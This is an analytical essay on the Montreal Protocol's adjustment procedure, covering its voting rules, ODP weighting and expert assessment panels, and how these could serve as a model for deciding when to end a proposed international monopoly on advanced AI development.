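# The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure as a model for ending an international AI monopoly

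## The ozone treaty and proposals for a single international AI developer

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty that limits the production and supply of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Ozone there filters the sun's ultraviolet light, and a thinner layer means more skin cancer and cataracts. Governments adopted the Protocol on 16 September 1987 under the Vienna Convention, a framework agreement, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. According to *The Montreal Protocol*, an overview by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the Protocol covers nearly 100 chemicals and is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified.

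The Montreal Protocol lets its member governments, known as parties, revise the limits on a chemical after experts have assessed the evidence. The revision binds all parties, including any that voted against it, and takes effect without ratification. This procedure is relevant to proposals to give a single international body the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. If governments set up such a body, they would eventually have to decide whether to end its monopoly, and they would need advice on whether ending it was safe.

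### What the Protocol limits and how governments count it

The best-known of the chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Others include the halons in fire extinguishers and methyl bromide, a fumigant. The Protocol sets a limit for each group and lowers it in steps. Developed countries first had to hold their CFCs at roughly the 1986 level, then cut them to a quarter of that level by 1994 and to zero by 1996.

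The steps have largely worked. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) puts the worldwide phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 per cent, and UNEP expects the ozone layer to recover by the middle of the century. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), governments' remaining work is to finish phasing out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which harm ozone much less than CFCs do, and to continue cutting back hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but warm the climate.

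The ceilings apply to production and consumption, which the treaty defines in special ways. Production is the amount a country makes, minus what it destroys by approved methods and what its factories use up as raw material for other chemicals. Recycled gas does not count. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, so it measures new supply rather than use. A country whose old refrigerators still run on CFCs from before the phase-out has a consumption of zero. These definitions let officials take their figures from a few factories and customs posts instead of inspecting every refrigerator.

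A tonne of one chemical can do far more damage than a tonne of another, so governments weight each by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), the ozone it destroys per kilogram compared with CFC-11, a common CFC whose value is 1.0. Take a country that makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11, exports 20 tonnes of it, and imports 50 tonnes of CFC-113, whose ODP is 0.8. Its consumption for that group of chemicals is

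(100 × 1.0) − (20 × 1.0) + (50 × 0.8) = 120 ODP tonnes.

The ceiling applies to the total for the group. This country could give up 40 tonnes of CFC-11 and import another 50 tonnes of CFC-113 without changing its score. It could not trade CFCs for halons, because halons are a separate group with its own ceiling. Ten tonnes of halon-1301, which has an ODP of 10, count as 100 toward that ceiling.

The weighting works in the other direction for HCFCs. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the ExCom97* (2025), by a campaign group that follows the treaty, puts the latest yearly HCFC consumption of all developing-country parties at 218,555 metric tonnes, or only 12,857 ODP tonnes. The average ODP is therefore about 0.06, close to the 0.055 that the Protocol assigns to HCFC-22.

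These weights are scientific estimates with legal force. A note in the annex to the Montreal Protocol describes the values for CFCs and halons as estimates to be revised periodically. Where scientists could give only a range for an HCFC, governments must use the highest figure. If the parties revise an ODP, a country's measured consumption changes even if its factories change nothing. HFCs have no ODP, and governments weight them by global warming potential, which expresses a gas as an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

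### Article 5 parties

Article 5 let a developing country delay the early controls by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person per year, in the weighted units above, when it joined or at any later time before 1999. For a country of 50 million people, the limit was 15,000 tonnes a year. Countries that qualify are known as Article 5 parties, and later controls also gave them more time. Methyl bromide had to reach zero in 2005 in developed countries and in 2015 in Article 5 parties. For HCFCs the dates are 2020 and 2030, with a small allowance afterwards for uses such as servicing old equipment.

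The other parties also pay into a Multilateral Fund that meets the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. UNEP counts over 8,600 projects worth more than $3.9 billion since the fund began in 1991. Under the treaty, a developing country's ability to comply depends on this money and on access to the new technology. A proposal that copies only the binding limit would therefore leave out the half of the bargain that helps developing countries comply.

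The Environmental Investigation Agency counts 147 Article 5 (developing) countries, and UNEP (2014) put the total number of parties at 197. Article 5 countries therefore make up roughly three-quarters of the parties, enough to win a two-thirds vote without any developed countries. The double majority rule prevents this by requiring that a vote to change the controls also win a majority within each of the two groups.

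### Adjustments, amendments and ordinary decisions

The Meeting of the Parties convenes each year and can take several kinds of action, which differ mainly in whom they bind and how soon.

An adjustment changes the amount or timing of controls on chemicals that the Protocol already lists, or the weights that governments use to count them. Before the parties act, the treaty's standing expert bodies, called assessment panels, report on the science and on substitutes. The parties then try to reach consensus and, if they fail, decide by a double-majority vote. An adjustment needs no ratification. The parties agreed on one set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), the formal notice of these changes, announced that most of them would enter into force "for all Parties" on 5 August 1996, eight months after the Vienna decision.

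Amendments change the treaty itself, for example by adding a new chemical to its lists, and they take effect much more slowly than adjustments. The rules are in *Article 9* of the Vienna Convention, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. After a meeting adopts an amendment, each government must ratify it separately. The amendment enters into force once two-thirds of the parties have ratified it, unless the protocol in question provides otherwise, and even then it binds only those that ratified. The parties adopted the Beijing Amendment, which among other things limited the production of HCFCs, in 1999. It entered into force in 2002, but the last ratification, by Mauritania, came only in December 2014, as UNEP reported. In 1990, governments recommended reviewing Article 9 to speed up amendments to protocols, as recorded in the Secretariat's *Decision II/16*,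 but the article still makes every amendment depend on ratification.

A Meeting of the Parties mostly passes ordinary decisions, which apply or administer the treaty as it stands. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/22*, for instance, the parties approved a budget of about $6 million for 2025. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). Some ordinary decisions also grant exemptions from the treaty's limits. The article on methyl bromide sets a limit of zero "save to the extent that the Parties decide" to allow uses they agree are critical, so the parties can grant a critical-use exemption that lets a farmer keep fumigating after the phase-out date without changing the treaty's schedule.

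The parties can use the faster adjustment procedure to change how much of a listed chemical a country may produce. Ending the restriction by taking the chemical off the list requires an amendment, as adding a chemical does, and amendments take longer because countries must ratify them.

### A proposal for one developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the clearest case for a monopoly in AI governance. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for systems that would outperform people at most economically valuable work. The paper proposes an international consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI models above a set amount of computing power, with a moratorium for everyone else. Below, "exclusivity" means a rule that only one international body may develop AI above a set capability or computing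 threshold.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) for a single training run. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 32 years to reach it, and a thousand such chips together would take about twelve days. The member states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs and support this with export controls on advanced chips. AI systems for narrow tasks, such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud, could continue as before.

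Their main reason is that testing a finished model, which many proposals for AI oversight rely on, comes too late. A system might gain dangerous abilities during training, so they think an overseer must be able to watch the training and stop it. Another reason is competition. Safer designs may be slower to build and less capable, so a company that chooses them falls behind one that does not. A developer without rivals could take the extra time. The consortium would start with models no more capable than existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and expand slowly. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop building.

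They choose to restrict computing power because it is physical and easy to detect. They cite an estimate by Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, that fewer than 100 organisations, and perhaps only 30, could gather enough of it to train a leading model. The approach resembles counting chemicals at the factory under the ozone treaty. Both schemes limit something officials can measure as a stand-in for the harm they want to prevent.

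Computing is a weaker stand-in for AI ability than weight is for ozone damage. A kilogram of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone today as it did in 1987, but better algorithms let developers get more ability from the same 10^24 operations. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed computing threshold therefore becomes less effective over time, and they propose lowering it repeatedly. They also acknowledge that many independent research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central facility, and that a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories might replace the single site.

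In their conclusion, the three authors cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent in which countries recognised a shared danger, agreed to phase out CFCs, and moved to HFCs as a safer technology. The example is sound evidence that governments can jointly restrict a profitable technology, but it gives less support to a monopoly. The Protocol limited every country's output and left any company free to invent and sell substitutes. It never reserved CFCs or their replacements for one producer. The authors also leave out that HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and that in 2016 the parties had to adopt the Kigali Amendment to control them too. The parties could do this because they had kept a working procedure for changing the rules.

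### Who could end the monopoly

The MAGIC paper contains no such procedure for its central rule, the consortium's exclusivity. Hausenloy and colleagues give no date on which exclusivity would end and name no body with the power to end it. They hope the consortium would lay the groundwork for long-term regulation of advanced AI, which may imply that the monopoly is transitional. The plan's safety tests govern only what the consortium may build next. It could move on to general-purpose systems once its earlier ones were "deemed to be sufficiently safe", but the paper does not specify who would make that judgment. The only change the authors foresee to the computing threshold is a reduction, and each reduction would widen the monopoly.

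A short paper that sets aside political feasibility and detailed rules can reasonably leave this open. Any government thinking of joining would still want an answer, because the obvious candidates to make the decision all have an interest in the outcome. The consortium would know most about whether its methods had made AI safe enough for others to develop, but it would lose its privileges if it said yes. Its staff would work under strict secrecy, so outsiders could not easily check its judgement. Member governments could overrule it, but some would have companies eager to re-enter the market, or armed forces with plans of their own.

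A procedure modeled on the ozone treaty's would divide the decision between experts and governments. Independent experts would examine whether certain conditions for ending exclusivity had been met and, if so, issue a certificate. Governments would then vote on whether to act on it, and the result would bind all of them. Because a decision would need both an expert finding and a political vote, this can be called a two-key procedure, after locks that open only when two people turn their keys. The drafters would also have to settle whether the monopoly would continue or lapse by default if no decision were reached.

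The term "two-key" is an interpretation and does not appear in the treaty. The Montreal Protocol provides only that the parties may decide on adjustments "based on the assessments" of the control measures, which they carry out with the help of expert panels. Whether this gives the experts a key, so that governments cannot act without a favourable finding, depends on the rest of the procedure and on how the parties have used it. An AI treaty would also need to distinguish between changing a restriction and abolishing it, as the ozone treaty does. If ending exclusivity counted as an adjustment, one vote could open AI development to everyone within months. If it counted as an amendment, each government would have to ratify it, and the monopoly might end in some countries years before others.

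## How an adjustment is made, step by step

Two provisions of the Montreal Protocol govern adjustments. Article 6 requires a regular assessment of the controls, and Article 2(9) sets out how governments propose a change, adopt it and bring it into force. Governments have rewritten parts of both since 1987, above all the voting rule, but the order of the steps has stayed the same.

### Assessment

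The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the official British print of the treaty, gives the original wording of Article 6. The article requires the parties to assess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, the parties convene panels of experts in those fields and decide who sits on them and what they study. The panels have a year to report their conclusions.

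Under this wording, the parties make the assessment using material from the panels. Under Article 2(9), the parties "may" then decide on changes based on the assessments. They do not have to strengthen a control that a report finds too weak, and they can act without a panel's recommendation. The text therefore guarantees the experts a place in the procedure but gives them no veto. Their actual influence depends on how the panels work and how governments treat their reports.

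The negotiators widened the experts' task late in the talks. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol on [Chlorofluorocarbons] [and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances]* (1987), dated two months before the treaty's adoption, provided for a single panel of scientists to review ozone loss and its effects on health, the environment and the climate. The final text added technical and economic experts, who could advise on whether industry could do without a chemical and at what cost.

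The first round moved quickly. Four panels were in place by October 1988, before the Protocol took effect, and they had finished their work by July 1989, when UNEP's *Note by the Executive Director* (1989) drew on their findings. The note warned that the 1987 limits would probably not prevent further ozone loss even if every country obeyed them. It also reported that industry could cut its use of the listed CFCs by 95 to 98 per cent by 2000 and stop using them by about 2005.

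The treaty requires assessments "at least every four years." UNEP's executive director took this to mean that panels could meet more often, perhaps every two years, if knowledge kept advancing at the same rate.

### Proposal

The secretariat must send any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Proposals for the London meeting of June 1990 therefore had to go out by the end of December 1989. UNEP wanted a working group to settle the wording by early September, because the secretariat needed time to translate and send the documents. The round took about twenty months, from the creation of the panels to the decision in London.

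Lawyers preparing for the London meeting had to sort the proposals into two documents. According to UNEP's *Report of the First Session of the Third Meeting*, one was a formal amendment for countries to ratify, and the other was a set of adjustments in the form of a decision. The parties tightened the limits on the original CFCs and halons by adjustment. They needed an amendment to add chemicals the treaty did not yet cover, including carbon tetrachloride and the solvent methyl chloroform.

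### What an adjustment can change

Article 2(9) lets the parties adjust the "scope, amount and timing" of limits on listed chemicals, as well as the chemicals' ODPs and global warming potentials. The Kigali Amendment, which brought HFCs under the treaty, added the power to adjust warming potentials. UNEP's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists Article 2(9)(a) among the amended provisions.

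Other changes to the treaty, including additions to and removals from the lists under Article 2(10), generally need an amendment. In its 1989 note, UNEP said that changes to the rules on trade with non-parties, to data reporting and to the assessment article also counted as amendments.

The adjustments of December 1995 illustrate how much the parties can change within these limits. As the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995) records, the parties lowered a percentage used to calculate the ceiling on HCFCs from 3.1 to 2.8. They also set 2010 as the date for developed countries to stop consuming methyl bromide, with exceptions for critical agricultural uses, and cut its ODP from 0.7 to 0.6. A later adjustment brought the 2010 date forward to 2005.

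Lowering the ODP did not let anyone use more methyl bromide. A country that consumed 1,000 tonnes in 1991, the reference year, had a baseline of 700 ODP tonnes at the old value and 600 at the new one. A limit of 75 per cent of the baseline comes to 750 tonnes of methyl bromide either way. The change cancels out because methyl bromide is the only chemical in its group. In a group of several chemicals, lowering one chemical's ODP could help a country that had recently switched to it, because the country's current consumption in ODP tonnes would fall by more than its baseline.

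The 1995 adjustments also added paragraphs to Article 5 with schedules for developing countries. UNEP's 1989 note had treated changes to that article's special terms as amendments. But the parties had since adopted UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), which required them to review the position of developing countries by 1995 and revise those countries' schedule if necessary. Governments had thus agreed, through an amendment, that a later meeting could change the schedule. An AI treaty could likewise specify which terms of the monopoly a meeting may change by vote and which can be changed only with ratification.

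### Whether an adjustment can loosen a control

The text appears to permit loosening the controls. Article 2(9) refers to "adjustments and reductions" of production or consumption, and the word "adjustments" would add little if every change had to be a reduction. The drafting history supports this reading. The July 1987 draft let the parties vote only on a "further reduction" from 1986 levels, with eventual elimination as the goal. The negotiators replaced this with broader wording about amounts and dates, which can move in either direction.

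There are arguments for a narrower reading. The preamble to the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* names eliminating ozone-depleting substances as the ultimate objective, and lawyers interpret a treaty's provisions in light of its purpose. Article 2(11) lets any party adopt stricter limits than the treaty requires, but no matching provision lets a party adopt looser ones. Anyone who wanted to raise a limit would have to explain how this served a treaty meant to eliminate the chemicals. The need to explain this would be a strong political obstacle, but not a legal bar. The parties could probably raise a limit or postpone a deadline by adjustment, as long as they based the decision on an assessment and followed the voting rule.

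A higher number in the treaty does not always relax a limit. The adjusted text allowed each country 150 per cent of its 1986 level of CFCs from July 1991 to December 1992. That period lasted eighteen months, so the yearly rate was still 100 per cent. The parties used the longer period to move from a July-to-June control year to the calendar year.

A looser limit would also constrain a dissenting government less than a tighter one. The limits are ceilings, so a government that opposed raising one could keep the old ceiling at home under Article 2(11) and would lose only the right to hold other countries to it. If a vote ended an AI monopoly on similar terms, governments that opposed the change could still ban advanced AI development within their own borders. But they could no longer rely on the treaty to prevent it elsewhere, which would probably matter more to them than being able to ban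 it at home.

### Consensus and the 1987 voting rule

At the meeting, the parties must make "every effort" to agree by consensus. They may vote only once those efforts are exhausted. Article 2(9) does not define exhaustion, set a minimum number of days or rounds of talks, or name anyone to decide whether the parties have tried hard enough. A reluctant minority can therefore draw out the discussion, but the others may call a vote if it holds out too long, which gives it a reason to settle.

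UNEP's *Article 2* reproduces the original voting rule from 1987. An adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those supporters had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. More than a third of the voters could therefore block a proposal, and so could any group of countries, however small, that consumed more than half of the chemicals. For example, if 60 parties voted and two of them accounted for 51 per cent of consumption, those two could block a proposal that the other 58 supported.

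Large consumers could block an adjustment without voting, because the rule measured the supporters' share of consumption against the total for all parties, including those that abstained or stayed away. The July 1987 draft had used global consumption as the total, but its legal drafters pointed out that countries outside the treaty might not supply figures.

The negotiators also gave weight to consumption in deciding when the Protocol would take effect. At least eleven countries representing two-thirds of estimated global consumption in 1986 had to join first (Gallagher 1992, *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*). The practical case for this was that a treaty without the main consumers would have done little for the ozone layer. In the late 1980s those consumers were mostly industrial countries, so giving weight to consumption gave them control over adjustments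 however many developing countries joined.

Under the 1987 weighting, a country that gave up the chemicals quickly would have lost influence over later votes to countries that delayed. Developed countries had to end their CFC consumption by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010, so the power to block adjustments would have passed from developed countries to the countries still using CFCs.

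### The double majority

In London, the parties replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities of the Article 5 parties and of the other parties. An adjustment still needs two-thirds of the votes overall, and all three counts include only parties present and voting. Each country has one vote regardless of its consumption, and a government that abstains or stays away no longer counts against the proposal.

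In an illustrative vote by 150 parties, 110 are Article 5 parties and 40 are not. A motion needs at least 100 votes in total, including at least 56 from Article 5 parties and 21 from the others. If all 110 Article 5 parties vote yes and the other 40 vote no, the motion has more than two-thirds of the total vote but fails because it lacks a majority among the other parties. The table shows this result and some closer ones.

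| Article 5 parties in favour (of 110) | Other parties in favour (of 40) | Total in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0 | 110 | Fails: no majority among the other parties |
| 110 | 20 | 130 | Fails: the other parties are tied |
| 110 | 21 | 131 | Passes |
| 60 | 40 | 100 | Passes |
| 59 | 40 | 99 | Fails: one vote short of two-thirds |

Twenty no votes from the 40 non-Article 5 parties are enough to block the motion, even though they are only 13 per cent of all the votes. Article 5 parties acting alone would need 51 no votes to deny it a two-thirds majority. The requirement for a majority of Article 5 parties makes no difference in this example. Even if all 40 other parties vote yes, a motion needs 60 Article 5 votes to reach the two-thirds threshold of 100, and 60 is a majority of the 110 Article 5 parties.

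The same is true now that membership has grown to 198 parties. If all 198 voted, including 147 Article 5 parties, 26 no votes from the other 51 could block an adjustment, while Article 5 parties alone would need 67. Although the rule formally treats the two groups alike, it now mainly protects the developed countries because there are fewer of them.

The treaty had far fewer parties when governments agreed to the rule. Gallagher counts 71 states and the European Economic Community in June 1991. Developing countries were fewer then, so the requirement could have protected them instead. If 60 parties voted and only 15 were Article 5 parties, the other 45 would have more than the 40 votes needed for two-thirds. Eight Article 5 parties could still block the adjustment by voting against it, because it would then lack a majority in their group.

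Compared with the 1987 rule, the double majority makes it harder for one or two large countries to block a decision and easier for a group of medium-sized ones. A government that would have relied on its high consumption to defeat an adjustment now needs allies. In an AI treaty, the choice between such rules would determine whether the leading AI powers could block a change on their own.

### Notice and entry into force

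Once the parties adopt an adjustment, the depositary must notify all of them "forthwith". The depositary is the United Nations Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's formal records. The adjustment takes effect six months after the date of that notice unless the parties have chosen another date. The Secretary-General issued the notice of the December 1995 adjustments on 5 February 1996, so most of them took effect that August. For the methyl bromide controls, the parties had chosen 1 January 1997.

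The adjustments that the parties adopted in Copenhagen in November 1992 took effect ten months later, on 22 September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. With the six months' notice before the meeting, a government can normally expect more than a year between receiving a proposal and having to obey it.

A government that voted against an adjustment cannot opt out of it while it remains in the treaty. In notes to the July 1987 draft, the legal drafters pointed out that the text left open whether changes adopted by majority vote would bind every country or only those that had agreed to them. The final version of Article 2(9) made adjustments binding on all parties.

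National legislatures have less say over adjustments than over amendments. The Copenhagen meeting adopted both an amendment and adjustments. Clinton (1993), in *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, asked the US Senate to consent to the amendment but enclosed the adjustments only for its information. He sent the message on 20 July 1993, two months before the adjustments took effect.

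### The cut that applied unless governments stopped it

In an ordinary adjustment, failure to agree leaves the existing limits in place. Under one control in the 1987 treaty, a tighter limit would take effect if the parties failed to agree. The treaty unconditionally required countries to cut their CFCs to 80 per cent of 1986 levels from July 1993. Under Article 2(4), they then had to cut them to 50 per cent from July 1998 "unless the Parties decide otherwise" by a special vote, taken in the light of the Article 6 assessments.

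Cancelling the cut required the votes of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, representing at least two-thirds of the parties' total CFC consumption. Countries that wanted to keep the cut could block its cancellation with just over a third of either the votes or the consumption. If no vote took place, the cut went ahead, so the governments that wanted the weaker rule had to assemble a large majority.

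The negotiators made cancellation harder in the final months of the talks. In the July 1987 draft, the countries voting to cancel needed to represent half of global consumption, and they had to decide within four years of the treaty's entry into force. The final text raised the share to two-thirds and dropped the deadline.

The stricter test in Article 2(4) also bears on whether governments could use Article 2(9) to loosen controls. Under the 1987 rule, the supporters of an ordinary adjustment had to account for only half of total consumption. The stricter test would have had little purpose if governments could have cancelled the 50 per cent cut by ordinary adjustment, so it must have governed that cut. Its presence suggests that the negotiators saw Article 2(9) mainly as a way to tighten controls, but it does not show that they meant to rule out loosening other limits.

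In 1990 the parties used an adjustment to replace the cut with a faster schedule, so they never had to decide whether to cancel it. Under the current text, CFC production and consumption must be zero except for uses the parties agree are essential. If they cannot agree on an exception, the stricter rule still applies.

An AI treaty could borrow the clause's mechanism by ending exclusivity on a set date unless two-thirds of governments voted to extend it. A deadlock would then lift the restriction, whereas a deadlock under the 1987 clause would have tightened restrictions. To keep the stricter rule as the default, the treaty would have to let exclusivity continue until governments voted to end it.

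## What the expert panels decide and what they leave to governments

Three expert panels advise the parties. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the state of the ozone layer, and the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how ozone loss affects health, crops and materials. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, or TEAP, reports on whether industry can replace the controlled chemicals and what that would cost. Technology and economics had separate panels in 1989, but the parties merged them after the first round of reports.

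The Ozone Secretariat's page *Assessment Panels* lists major assessments in 1989, 1991, 1994, 1998 and 2002. TEAP also reports every year and answers questions from the parties. For example, it reviews requests for critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide. Most of the questions are narrow. One task on UNEP's list of TEAP's work is to assess whether new propellants for medical inhalers are available, workable, affordable and safe, and how widely manufacturers have adopted them.

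### Who sits on TEAP

The parties set TEAP's current terms of reference in 2012, in UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*. The panel should have about 18 to 22 members, including two or three co-chairs. Most of the others lead its technical options committees, which are standing groups of about 20 experts, each covering a set of uses. TEAP can also create temporary groups for single tasks, normally for a year at most.

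Governments nominate TEAP's members, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for terms of up to four years, renewable if their governments nominate them again. Each committee's co-chairs appoint its other members after consulting TEAP and the expert's government. About half the experts at both levels should come from Article 5 countries.

No member may be a current representative of a party, and members may not take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. TEAP can dismiss a member by a two-thirds vote, and the member can appeal to the next Meeting of the Parties. The rules do not let a government recall an expert during a term, but it can decline to renominate one whose work it dislikes, which may make some members cautious.

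The terms of reference set no minimum or maximum for members who work in industry and call only for a mix of perspectives and affiliations, balanced as far as possible. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002), an essay by Edward Parson, a historian of the treaty, reports that most participants in the early technology work came from companies that used the chemicals, and others from industry associations, governments, universities and campaign groups.

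TEAP publishes a table of the expertise it has and the expertise it needs. In UNEP's *Decision XXXI/8*, the parties asked governments to consult this table before nominating anyone, and told the secretariat to post the nomination forms where other governments could read them. A year earlier, they had urged governments to use the table, which suggests that some nominations had not matched the panel's needs. They also asked for people who understood energy efficiency and safety standards, because the Kigali Amendment had given TEAP new subjects to cover.

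### How the experts agree on a report

TEAP and its committees write their reports by consensus and must "reflect any minority views appropriately". The rules do not define "appropriately", so the experts decide whether a dissenter gets a sentence or a separate statement. Outsiders cannot attend the meetings or see the drafts, but anyone may submit information, and the co-chairs must respond to public comments on a report.

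When a committee finishes a report, TEAP may attach comments, but it may correct only factual and editorial errors, and only with the agreement of the committee's co-chairs. The report then goes to the Meeting of the Parties. Governments cannot rewrite it first, whereas their representatives negotiate the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) lists this direct, "unedited and uncensored" advice among the foundations of the Montreal Protocol's success.

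Consensus with recorded dissent works well for advice, because governments can weigh the disagreement, but less well for deciding whether to issue a certificate. If 19 of 20 experts found that an AI monopoly was no longer needed and one disagreed, governments would have to know whether the certificate had been issued. An AI treaty would therefore need a voting rule for its experts as well as for its governments.

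### Whether governments must follow the experts

The treaty gives the panels no veto and does not oblige governments to follow their findings. A government that opposed an adjustment might argue that the adjustment was not "based on the assessments", as Article 2(9) requires, because TEAP's findings contradicted it. This argument would probably fail, since the parties themselves make the assessments under Article 6.

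Neither article names anyone to check whether a decision fits the evidence. TEAP's terms of reference bar it from evaluating or recommending policy. It can report that industry could stop using a chemical by a certain year, but governments decide whether to require this.

The words "based on" still require the parties to have an assessment before they adopt an adjustment. If they adopted one without it, an outvoted government would have good grounds to object. But the parties do not have to follow the experts' conclusions. An AI treaty with the same wording would let governments end exclusivity against their experts' advice, or keep it after the experts had found it unnecessary. To make the experts' certificate a real condition, the drafters would have to forbid a vote without one.

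Governments also choose most of the questions that the panels study. TEAP provides information and recommendations "when specifically requested", so it cannot open an inquiry on its own initiative. The main safeguard is that Article 6 requires an assessment at least every four years, whether or not governments would welcome the results. A similar fixed review would matter for an AI monopoly, since member governments that benefited from the monopoly might never ask whether it was still needed.

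### The technology assessment of 1989

Before the London meeting of June 1990, the Technology Review Panel, TEAP's predecessor, had to work out how far industry could reduce its use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and by when. According to UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989), which combined the findings of all four panels, the technology panel considered a reduction technically feasible if substitutes or other processes could do the job without substantially affecting the "properties, performance and reliability" of goods and services. This definition left out cost, which the economics panel examined separately.

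A group of 110 experts from 22 countries produced the technology panel's report. They relied mainly on studies by five committees, covering refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and halons. According to UNEP's record of the report, they also used submissions and presentations made directly to the panel.

The committees assessed each use of CFCs separately. Foam manufacturers, who consumed a quarter of the world's CFCs, could cut their use by 60 to 70 per cent by 1993 and by at least 95 per cent by 1995. Companies that cleaned electronics and metal parts with CFC-113 could stop by 2000. Makers of spray cans already had alternatives for nearly everything except some medical products. Refrigeration would take longer, because many cars and refrigerators designed for CFCs would still be running after 2000.

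The panel based its estimate that industry could give up nearly all the listed CFCs by 2000 on these studies. It expected HCFCs to replace up to 30 per cent of the CFC market and HFCs another 10 per cent, with other products and processes meeting the remaining demand. These projections assumed that the new chemicals would prove safe, but the final test results were at least three years away.

The experts disagreed about halons. Most thought conservation and other kinds of fire protection would allow a complete phase-out by 2005. Some thought users could cut their use by at most 60 per cent within five years without new chemicals, and others thought it was too early to set any schedule. The synthesis reported all three positions.

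Governments helped to write that synthesis. Delegates met in Nairobi in August and September 1989 to review UNEP's July *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989). UNEP's *Final Report* (1989) on the meeting describes a drafting group led by a Norwegian delegate. The group's changes had to be based on the panels' own reports. By November the feasible cut in CFCs had changed from "95-98%" to "at least 95 per cent". For methyl chloroform, a "virtual" phase-out by 2000 had become a cut of at least 90 per cent.

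Some changes were more about fairness than chemistry. Several delegations complained that few experts from developing countries had taken part, with only two on the economics panel. Some also objected to a passage about joint responsibility for the problem. The November version attributed the problem mainly to developed countries' use of the chemicals.

Experts and governments were also less separate than they are now. Victor Buxton of Canada chaired both the technology panel and the Nairobi meeting at which governments reviewed its work. Under TEAP's present rules, current government representatives cannot serve on the panel.

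At the Nairobi meeting, Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, used the findings to propose cutting CFC consumption by 95 per cent by 2000 and ending it by 2005. Several governments wanted to move faster. Many had endorsed a phase-out by 2000 in the Helsinki Declaration of May 1989, two months before the panels finished. A British minister said in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, *HC Deb 28 November 1989 vol 162 c156W*, 1989) that the United Kingdom was pressing for cuts of 50 per cent in 1991–92 and 85 per cent in 1995–96, with a phase-out in 2000.

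The table compares the November synthesis with the limits that governments adopted for developed countries in London.

| Chemicals | What the experts judged feasible | What governments adopted in June 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| The five original CFCs | Cut of at least 95% by 2000, the rest 5–10 years later | Cuts of 50% by 1995 and 85% by 1997, zero by 2000 |
| Halons | No agreement; most experts thought zero by 2005 was possible | Cut of 50% by 1995, zero by 2000 except for essential uses |
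| Carbon tetrachloride | Zero by 2000 | Cut of 85% by 1995, zero by 2000 |
| Methyl chloroform | Cut of at least 90% by 2000 | Cut of 70% by 2000, zero by 2005 |

Governments went further than the experts on CFCs and halons but did less than the experts thought possible on methyl chloroform. They could not have chosen 2000 as the end date for CFCs if the panel's estimate had been binding. The experts disagreed about halons, so governments set an early date and allowed exemptions for essential uses. Methyl chloroform had the weakest of the four schedules, and UNEP recorded that governments soon asked the panels for the earliest feasible date for phasing it out.

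### Whether technology or science drove the tighter limits

Parson argues that technology assessment was central to the treaty's success. He says that by 2002 the parties had reduced ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 per cent, far more than the 1987 text required. According to Parson, governments had known for years that CFCs might be dangerous, but supporters of controls could not prove that industry could manage without CFCs. In 1979, the Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 per cent, whatever it was willing to pay, and the National Academy of Sciences put the limit at 50 per cent.

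The 1987 treaty changed the incentives of companies that used CFCs, which now faced a 50 per cent cut, with further cuts likely, and needed help to meet it. The technology panel let their engineers work with engineers from other companies, under protection from antitrust law. While assessing the alternatives, the engineers also improved them and told colleagues in their industries about them. Governments could then tighten the limits, which gave companies another reason to take part. Parson points out that assessing a technology, unlike assessing the atmosphere, can change the thing being assessed.

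Figures from Britain show that companies were moving ahead of the rules, as Parson says. Hansard's *HC Deb 05 June 1990 vol 173 cc433-4W* (1990) describes a report which found that the country had halved its CFC consumption between 1986 and 1989, almost ten years before the treaty required it, and judged that it could end nearly all CFC use by 1997. But the technology panel finished its first report only in July 1989, so it can hardly have caused most of that reduction. The 1987 limits, public pressure and companies' expectations of stricter rules are more likely causes.

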